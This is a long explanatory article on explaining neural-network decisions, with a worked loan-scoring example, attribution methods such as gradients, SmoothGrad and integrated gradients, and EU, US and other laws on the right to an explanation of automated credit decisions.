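# Explaining the decisions of deep neural networks: sensitivity analysis, examples and surrogate models, and what the law asks for

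## What is there to explain in a neural network's decision, and who needs the explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why a model produced a given output. Much of it concerns deep neural networks. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) mentions banks that evaluate loans with such networks, hospitals that use them in diagnosis and police agencies that search video with them. These networks follow rules that a training algorithm finds in data, not rules written by a programmer. A bank therefore has no written rules to consult when a loan applicant asks why it said no, even though laws in several places entitle the applicant to an answer.

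### From numbers to a decision

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as an applicant's income and debts, and passes it through a series of layers made of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A layer of these units turns its input h into ReLU(Wh + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of biases. The results go on to the next layer, and one last weighted sum gives the output. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the full formula. A network is called "deep" if it has several layers. Without the nonlinear functions, the depth would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is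 itself a weighted sum.

A training algorithm sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary values, runs past cases through the network, compares the outputs with what happened (for example, whether a borrower repaid) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many times. The procedure does not favour weights that a person could interpret.

A made-up network with two inputs shows what comes out. It scores loan applicants from x1, their income, and x2, their debt, both in units of €10,000:

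f = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 − 4)

The bank approves the loan if f is at least 2. Take an applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €20,000, or (3, 2) for short. The first unit gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1 and the second gives ReLU(3 − 4) = 0, so the score is 1 and the bank refuses. (With a single layer of two units the network is hardly deep, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Anyone can read this network by eye. Each unit is either on or off, which makes four cases:

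| Applicant | Units that are on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Income up to €40,000, no higher than debt | neither | 0 |
| Income up to €40,000, higher than debt | first | x1 − x2 |
| Income above €40,000, no higher than debt | second | 2x1 − 8 |
| Income above €40,000, higher than debt | both | 3x1 − x2 − 8 |

The bank's whole lending policy follows from the table. Up to an income of €40,000, the bank lends to applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least €20,000. Between €40,000 and €50,000, the maximum debt it accepts rises by €3 for every extra euro of income. From €50,000 upwards, it lends to everyone regardless of debt, which its managers probably did not intend. Real networks can have similar oddities, and finding them is one reason to want explanations.

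A list of the weights would have shown none of this. The network is nine numbers: 1, −1, 1 and 0 for the weights the two units give income and debt, 0 and −4 for their biases, and 1, 2 and 0 for the final sum. A network with different weights can make exactly the same decision about everyone, because 2·ReLU(x1 − 4) and ReLU(2x1 − 8) are the same function. The effect of a weight also depends on which units are on for a given applicant. For (3, 2), the weight of 2 has no effect because the second unit is off.

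Real networks work the same way, but they have too many regions to list in a table. Any ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example with three regions, but calls listing them all for a real network "wildly impractical". The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). In experiments with trained networks, it appears to grow more slowly, as the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. Even at that rate, doubling the units in a network with twenty inputs would multiply the regions by about a million.

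For a single applicant, a computer can immediately find the right region and its formula, and some explanation methods begin there. At (3, 2), the formula is income minus debt. This is exact within the region, but it doesn't show that above €40,000 each euro of income can count three times.

Even a reader with unlimited patience might not understand a network's decision, because the features it has learned may not be ones that people use. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of image classifiers that misclassify images when someone adds noise too faint for a human to see.

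### What counts as an explanation

Ras and colleagues treat any information as an explanation if it helps a user understand why a model decides as it does. This definition is broad and needs some distinctions to be of much use.

A post-hoc explanation is computed from a finished model and plays no part in the model's decision. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be tested like any other. Its example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast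 doubt on that interpretation.

A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. The lending policy above is a global explanation, while "Your income exceeded your debt by €10,000, and at your income we require €20,000" is a local one. For complex models, people usually have to settle for local explanations, which McDermid and colleagues report are far more common.

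Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that €30,000 is below its minimum income. This explanation is plausible but false, since an applicant with the same income and no debt scores 3 and gets the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be one where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

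Unfaithful explanations can still help people make better decisions, so testing whether decisions improve won't reliably catch them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

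Researchers measure faithfulness indirectly because nobody can directly observe which of the numbers inside a network amount to its reasons, even though every number can be inspected. They might, for instance, delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, since an explanation simplifies and must lose something. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs.

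Fidelity is a narrower notion that applies when the explanation is itself a model that can make decisions. It measures how often those decisions match the original model's. For example, the rule "approve if income exceeds debt by at least €20,000" has 100 per cent fidelity to the example network among applicants who earn up to €40,000. But for someone who earns €50,000 and owes €50,000, the rule's decision differs from the network's. Fidelity therefore depends on which applicants we test. Even a perfect match would show only that the two models make the same decisions, and concluding that they work alike requires a further assumption.

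A medical example from McDermid and colleagues shows why faithful explanations need to be distinguished from plausible ones. They compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The networks were about equally accurate, at 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. They then applied DeepLIFT, a method that scores each input by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. By these scores, one network gave age and gender almost no importance, less than the other did, and put more weight on things a clinician would look at, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. McDermid and colleagues count this in its favour. That seems reasonable, but only if DeepLIFT's scores are faithful. If they are not, the agreement with clinical knowledge makes the explanation plausible but is little evidence of how the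 network decides.

### Three families of method

Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly an output depends on each input. The analyst either changes the inputs and records how the output changes, or calculates the effect of a small change. The result is usually an attribution, a list that gives one number for each input, such as income or debt. For a picture, the numbers are shown as a heatmap over the pixels.

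Other methods explain a decision through examples. Some find cases in the training data, such as the past borrowers whose records most influenced the applicant's score. Others invent a version of the applicant with different figures who would have got the loan, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. McDermid and colleagues compare reasoning from examples to the way courts reason from precedent.

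Another approach is to fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula, to the network's outputs and interpret that model instead of the network. This simpler model is called a surrogate, and Ras and colleagues classify the approach as "distillation". The families of methods overlap. LIME, a popular method that fits a linear formula to the network's behaviour around a single input, can reasonably be classified as distillation, as Ras and colleagues do, or as a feature-importance method, as McDermid and colleagues do.

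Attribution is the dominant approach to explanation, at least in finance. In a survey of 118 firms for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81 per cent of those using AI applied some explainability method. The most common methods were feature importance (72 per cent) and SHAP (64 per cent), which divides a model's output among its inputs.

But the models these firms explain are often not neural networks. Across all kinds of financial business, gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, made up 32 per cent of the AI uses they reported, and transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, made up 10 per cent. For credit, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds that tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) have consistently beaten neural networks on typical data in a decade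 of benchmarks. One explanation is that trees work with thresholds, as do many features of a loan application, such as grade bands and debt ratios. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) also describes boosted trees as a strong default choice for credit scoring in production. Still, neural networks appear beside regression and decision trees among the methods most EU banks reported in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence.

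Some of the evidence about explanations in lending therefore comes from tree ensembles. It carries over to neural networks fairly well for methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. The same is not true of methods that use the slope of the output, because a tree ensemble's output moves in steps and is flat in between. The same benchmarks also bear on Rudin's argument. In them, tree ensembles had a "material but not overwhelming" advantage over a form of logistic regression, which is much more readable, so lenders may give up only a modest amount of performance by using a readable model.

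### Operators and affected persons

Two kinds of people outside the development team receive explanations, and they want different things from them. Operators, such as loan officers or doctors, use the system's output at work. Affected people are the ones the decisions are about. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) makes the same distinction, based on a review of legal requirements.

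An operator has to decide how far to rely on the output. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when starting to use it (a global explanation) and later, with a patient in the room, the reasoning behind that patient's score (a local explanation). The doctor may also have information that the model lacks, such as a biopsy result, and an explanation can help the doctor judge whether that information should change the conclusion.

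A person affected by a decision usually encounters the system only once, through somebody else. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates two ways of responding to the decision. In recourse, the person accepts the decision as correct and looks for steps towards a better one later. For example, the applicant at (3, 2) pays off €10,000 of debt, scores 2 and gets the loan. In contestation, the person believes the decision was wrong. Perhaps €10,000 of that debt is a loan the applicant repaid last year and the bank never updated its file. Removing it would also bring the score to 2, but the bank would have to correct its records instead of the applicant having to find €10,000. The explanation "your debt was too high" works quite well for recourse, but to contest the decision the applicant needs to see the figure the bank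 used. Freiesleben and colleagues find that research has concentrated on recourse, and suspect that one reason is that decision makers have little incentive to provide evidence against themselves.

An affected person may want information that none of the three families of methods provides. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of how uncertain the model was about the case, which hardly counts as an explanation but could help to get a decision overturned. People may also want a justification, a good reason why the bank should weigh income and debt in this way. McDermid and colleagues state that XAI methods cannot supply one. The methods describe what a model does, and the reasons have to come from the people who built it and chose to use it.

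Neither group has been the main audience in practice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) interviewed organisations and found that local explanations went mostly to engineers and data scientists checking a model before release. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) collects more recent accounts from 13 banks. The banks said they use credit-scoring models to support human decisions, but often automate decisions on small retail loans. They differed over what keeping a "human in the loop" involves, and in some cases it meant only that a member of staff explains the decision if the customer asks.

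## What does the law require people to be told?

A refused loan applicant in the European Union can turn to three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that software makes about people on its own. The Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans. The AI Act covers a list of sensitive uses of AI, including credit scoring, but it is unclear whether its right to an explanation applies yet. Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, before any of them used neural networks.

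### Did the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

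Article 15(1)(h) also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. They can request it from the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process their data. Articles 13 and 14 use the same wording to require controllers to provide this information unprompted, around the time they obtain the data.

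The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, but in none of these articles. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not create rights of their own, and lawyers argued for years about what this implied. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to have a particular decision explained. They pointed out that legislators had put the word in the preamble and left it out of Article 22. They added that Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision exists, when a firm can only describe its system in general terms. If the same words mean the same thing in Article 15, a refused applicant gets the same general description. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is hardly meaningful unless it helps people to use their rights.

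Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, gives another reason to reject the narrow reading. A request under Article 15 would be pointless if it produced only the general description the firm already owed everyone, and the firm can say more once it has made its decision.

On the narrow reading, a bank must give only a global explanation of its system, whereas the wider reading requires it to give the refused applicant a local explanation of the decision.

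The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who makes the decision when a bank relies on another company's credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman whose loan application the bank then refused. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. On that view, SCHUFA would have no obligations to her under Article 22, and the bank would have to explain a calculation it had never seen. In December 2023 the Court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out, the ruling left open how much the agency would have to explain.

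### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the judgment. It refused because an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

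That ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK sued again in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also said that the agency should supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

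The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information that the agency gave CK, including her score, showed very good credit standing. Yet according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not pay €10 a month. The calculation the agency had described to her did not seem to be the one used to refuse her the contract.

The CJEU sided with the wider reading in the old dispute, finding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. It reasoned from the right to contest a decision in Article 22(3). People can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the information must be good enough to let them contest it. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if the operations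 are complex. The person must also be able to tell which of their data were used in the decision.

The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. If the example bank from the previous section sent its refused applicant the formula f = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 − 4) and the threshold of 2, it would describe the system completely and exactly but still not meet its duty. For a real network, the equivalent would be a file of perhaps millions of weights. A right to explanation therefore would not force firms to publish their models, but somebody has to simplify them, and any simplified account may no longer be true.

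The Court suggested that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation. The refused loan applicant, for example, might be told that the loan would have been approved with €10,000 less debt. Radtke expects statements of this kind to become useful well beyond the case. That may be right, but the Court did not say that they always suffice. Its suggestion concerned profiling like that in CK's case, and it left the assessment to the national court.

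The court also held that the agency must explain why the profile that lost CK the contract differed from the "equal weighting" result it had sent her. Telling her what would have changed the wrong calculation would presumably not be enough.

The CJEU gave CK less scope for verification than the Vienna court had wanted. She can check that her data are correct, because the opening words of Article 15(1) entitle her to see them. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or hold that she must receive enough information to test for herself whether the explanation matches the formula.

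The ruling is firmer on trade secrets. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law precludes an Austrian statute that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. When a company claims secrecy, a public body can also compare the material with what the company told the customer, which may matter more than the disclosure itself. If the company instead sends the customer a readable but wrong explanation, no such check happens unless the customer complains.

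### Decisions that a human signs off

All of this depends on the word "solely". Many banks told the European Central Bank that their credit models support human decisions rather than replace them. If a loan officer merely passes on the score, Article 22 probably still applies under the SCHUFA ruling. If the officer weighs the score against other evidence and could easily have decided differently, the case for applying Article 22 is much weaker, and so is the case for a right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

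The revised Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, goes further for borrowers. Its Article 18(8) applies where a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment is only partly automated. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance for the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Borrowers rely on the national laws that implement it, which can differ in wording and may be late. The directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages.

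The directive also changes who has to answer the applicant. After SCHUFA, the GDPR duty can fall on a credit agency that the applicant has never dealt with, whereas under Article 18(8) of the directive the applicant asks the lender. A lender that buys a score therefore needs enough information from the agency to explain it.

The GDPR itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part about the AI Act became law in July 2026. The rest, including the GDPR part, had not become law when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* was published, and usd AG's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

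The GDPR part of the Commission's proposal would recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions, and would add that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also let firms refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The duty to explain would formally remain, since the proposal doesn't change the wording of Article 15(1)(h) or the right to contest. The new limit on access requests seems the bigger risk to that duty, because a refused applicant who wants the explanation in order to sue might have to argue about their motive before getting any information.

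### Article 86 of the AI Act, and the separate duties towards operators

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with affected people and operators in different places and in different terms.

Article 86 of the Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. The decision must be based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, among other fields. (Article 86 leaves out the entry for critical infrastructure.) The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain from the "deployer", the organisation using the system, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making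 procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 seems to cover more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, although Radtke thinks that the GDPR and Article 86 cover more or less the same ones, because AI decisions about a person nearly always involve processing that person's data. Suppose a recruiter reads a system's ranking of candidates and rejects the lowest ten. Article 86 plainly covers this decision because the recruiter made it on the basis of the system's output. Article 22 may not cover it, because it is arguable whether the decision was "solely" automated.

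But under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, Radtke expects the GDPR to cover most of what a person would want to know about the decision, leaving Article 86 to cover mainly the system's role. Consumer borrowers can now also request much of that information under the Consumer Credit Directive. Job applicants and students probably have the most to gain from Article 86, because they have no comparable directive.

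Article 86 may not help patients. It covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and an AI system in a medical device is usually high-risk because of the product rules in Annex I. A patient whose doctor relies on such a system therefore has no claim under Article 86 unless the use also appears in Annex III, as emergency triage does.

The law does more for the doctor. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to make those systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any information the system can provide to explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly with whatever interpretation tools are available, and disregard or reverse the output. They must also be able to stay aware of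 automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

These are design duties that a provider must meet before any decision is made. They give the loan officer a usable tool and training material, but no right for the loan applicant to ask for anything. A system that satisfies them doesn't necessarily produce an answer the applicant could understand.

### Does Article 86 apply now?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the AI Omnibus, postponed much of the AI Act a few days before its main start date of 2 August 2026. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products. Articles 13 and 14 are in Section 2, so their duties towards operators also start on those dates.

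The Omnibus neither amended Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, nor gave it a new date. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* confirms that everything without a special date has applied since 2 August 2026. On the plain wording, the right to an explanation therefore already applies.

General advice from law firms fits this reading but doesn't address the point. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date for all remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* treats obligations that the amendments left alone the same way. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) more loosely treats the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems as a block that moves to the new dates, but some of the dates in its timeline are plainly wrong.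 Neither A&O Shearman nor Data Protection Report mentions Article 86.

The first of two serious objections to the plain reading concerns the term "high-risk". Article 6(2), which makes an Annex III system high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Tufarelli and La Porta (2026) note in *Digital Omnibus sull'IA* that the postponement covers classification as well as the requirements and duties. A bank could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list exists whether or not the duties in Chapter III have started.

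The other objection, which may be harder to answer, comes from Article 111(2). If a system is already on the market or in service when Chapter III starts to apply, "this Regulation" applies to the companies that supply and use it only if its design later changes significantly. The provision makes an exception for the Act's outright prohibitions but not for Article 86. Read literally, it would exempt every Annex III system in use today, since all of them predate December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

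EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that this rule gives companies a reason to launch early. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change, because lenders retrain their models regularly. One argument against reading the rule literally is that the recital on this grace period is mainly about providers and certifying products, which have little to do with a duty to explain a decision to somebody. Another is that Article 86 would then take effect in 2026 but bind practically nobody for over a year.

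The duty to register high-risk systems has caused the same confusion. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, registration appeared to have moved to the second half of 2027, although the Omnibus did not postpone the article that creates the duty.

So Article 86 formally applies, but a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on it alone until a court has ruled on these objections. The GDPR is the safer basis for a request. The AI Act leaves GDPR rights as they are, and the Omnibus kept that rule, so the postponements don't affect those rights.

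### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires them to state the principal reasons and to be specific. A lender can't say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. It usually has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and may either include the reasons or explain how to request them.

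Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

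The applicant from the example bank might therefore receive a letter giving the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form. This reason is true and easy to read, but the applicant could not tell from it how large the gap was, what would have closed it, or whether the bank had the right figure for the debt.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different main reasons. Suppose, with made-up figures, that people who just pass at the example bank earn €32,000 and owe €10,000 on average, while all applicants average €38,000 and €19,000. Our applicant earns €30,000 and owes €20,000. Compared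 with people who just passed, the applicant earns €2,000 less and owes €10,000 more, so the main reason is debt. Compared with all applicants, the applicant earns €8,000 less and owes only €1,000 more, so the main reason is income. The lender could defend either letter, and the commentary does not require it to tell the applicant which comparison it used. Both methods suit scorecards that add up points for each factor. A neural network has no separate points to compare, so a lender that uses one has to find some equivalent.

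The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. It also warned that post-hoc explanations approximate the model and that the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023 it said that lenders can't tick the closest item on the sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason.

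The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and circulars are not binding rules anyway, so these two circulars are weak support for a case. But the duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for algorithms that nobody understands.

### Colorado, Quebec and the United Kingdom

Colorado's 2024 statute on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, covered lending as well as areas such as jobs, housing and insurance. As enacted, it required a deployer that made an adverse decision to state the principal reasons, including how and how much the AI system contributed to the decision, and the types and sources of data it used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The statute also let the state's attorney general write detailed rules. In 2025, before the law took effect, the legislature moved its start from February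 to 30 June 2026. The 2024 text shows what legislators wanted explained, but what a Colorado company must explain today depends on later amendments and any rules made under them.

Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required a business that makes a decision about a person exclusively by automated means to tell them so. On request, the business must also disclose the personal information it used and the reasons, principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. The person can have the information corrected and can put their case to a member of staff who is able to review the decision.

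The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and then loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms there can now automate significant decisions more freely, but they must still give people information about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The CJEU's 2025 ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

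### Five tests for an explanation

None of these laws specifies a technique. A lender may use any method, provided the explanation it gives the person has certain properties, which are surprisingly similar across the laws.

| Test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The explanation is about this decision | The CJEU's right to an explanation of the result; the "main elements of the decision" in Article 86; the specific reasons in Regulation B |
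| It is true of the system | The procedure and principles "actually applied" in *Dun & Bradstreet*; the factors really scored, in the commentary to Regulation B |
| The recipient can understand it | The GDPR's requirement of concise and intelligible information; similar wording in Article 86 and the Consumer Credit Directive |
| It supports a challenge | The right to contest in Article 22(3) of the GDPR; the right to a review in the Consumer Credit Directive |
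| It states the system's role in the decision | Article 86; the directive's explanation of how automated processing affected the decision; Colorado's 2024 text |

No single law clearly imposes all five tests. Regulation B is strict about truth and specificity, but it does little to help people challenge a decision, and its drafters had no reason to address a machine's role. The GDPR does not explicitly require an account of the system's role, perhaps because Article 22 assumes that the machine made the decision alone. The tests therefore describe what a careful lender would aim for across these legal systems, and failing one does not automatically break the law everywhere.

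An explanation can easily meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. The letter saying that the example bank refused the applicant because of an income below its minimum is about the decision, and anyone can understand it, but it is false. The bank's formula accurately describes the system, but almost nobody could use it. A sentence such as "your debt was too high" is true and clear, but an applicant cannot use it to challenge the refusal without knowing the figure the bank used.

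Truth is the hardest test for an affected person to apply. CK could see that something was wrong only because she had been refused despite a very good score. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a poor score with the same claim about equal weighting, she would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

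## How does input sensitivity analysis work?

Statisticians and engineers used sensitivity analysis on computer models long before anyone needed to explain a neural network. They mostly wanted to know which inputs matter across all cases, and their standard measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

S_i = Var(E[f | x_i]) / Var(f)

E[f | x_i] is the average output among cases with the same value of x_i, and Var is the variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread. The index is the share of the output's variance that x_i accounts for on its own.

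Suppose the example bank gets four kinds of applicant equally often, with incomes of €30,000 or €50,000 and debts of €10,000 or €20,000. Its network, f = ReLU(x1 − x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 − 4), gives them scores of 2, 1, 6 and 5. Income accounts for about 94 per cent of the variance in these scores and debt for about 6 per cent. This explanation is global, so it is the same for every applicant. But the applicant at (3, 2), who scored 1 and needed 2, wants to know why the bank refused them. Researchers have developed methods that produce an attribution for a single input.

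### Slopes and contributions

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which lists the slope of the output for each input:

∇f = (∂f/∂x1, ∂f/∂x2)

Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training to find such slopes for the weights, can also find them for the inputs in a single pass back through the network. At (3, 2) the network's formula is x1 − x2, so the gradient is (1, −1). An extra €1,000 of income would raise the score by the same amount as €1,000 less debt. Knowing this helps an applicant who wants a better score, and here the slope happens to stay the same for the whole €10,000 that the applicant needs.

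The gradient is a poor guide to why an input gets its score. An applicant at (2, 3) has more debt than income. Both units are off, so the score is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0), which suggests that neither figure matters. But without the debt, the same applicant would score 2 and get the loan. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this a failure of "sensitivity", because a feature can be the only difference between two inputs with different scores and still have a gradient of zero.

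Slopes can also jump about. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked at the slopes for one pixel in an image classifier and found that they changed sharply between versions of a picture that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input n times and average the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + noise)

SmoothGrad's developers judged the results by eye. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best pictures, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference. For the applicant at (3, 2), noise with a standard deviation of €10,000 on each figure gives an average gradient of about (1.08, −0.76). Debt counts for less than it did without noise because in some copies it exceeds income, and the score then stops responding to it. Income counts for slightly more because some copies earn over €40,000,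 where each extra euro adds more to the score. SmoothGrad therefore describes the average sensitivity across a group of similar applicants, and whoever sets the noise level decides how similar they are.

Another adjustment is to multiply each slope by the input's value, x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. The product estimates how much the input contributed to the output, rather than how sensitive the output is to changes in it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. After ten years, the first is worth 1.05 times the money put in and the second ten times. An investor with a spare dollar should compare the slopes and choose the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would have produced $105,000 of the final $115,000.

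For our applicant, gradient times input gives 3 for income and −2 for debt, which add up to the score of 1. The values don't always add up to the score. An applicant at (5, 1) is in a region where the formula is 3x1 − x2 − 8. Gradient times input gives (15, −1), a total of 14, but the score is 6. The difference is the constant −8 in the formula, which the method doesn't assign to either input.

### Integrated gradients

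Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions and totals that don't match. The method needs a baseline x′, an input to compare with. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each average slope by the distance that input has moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

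In practice, a computer averages over a number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough.

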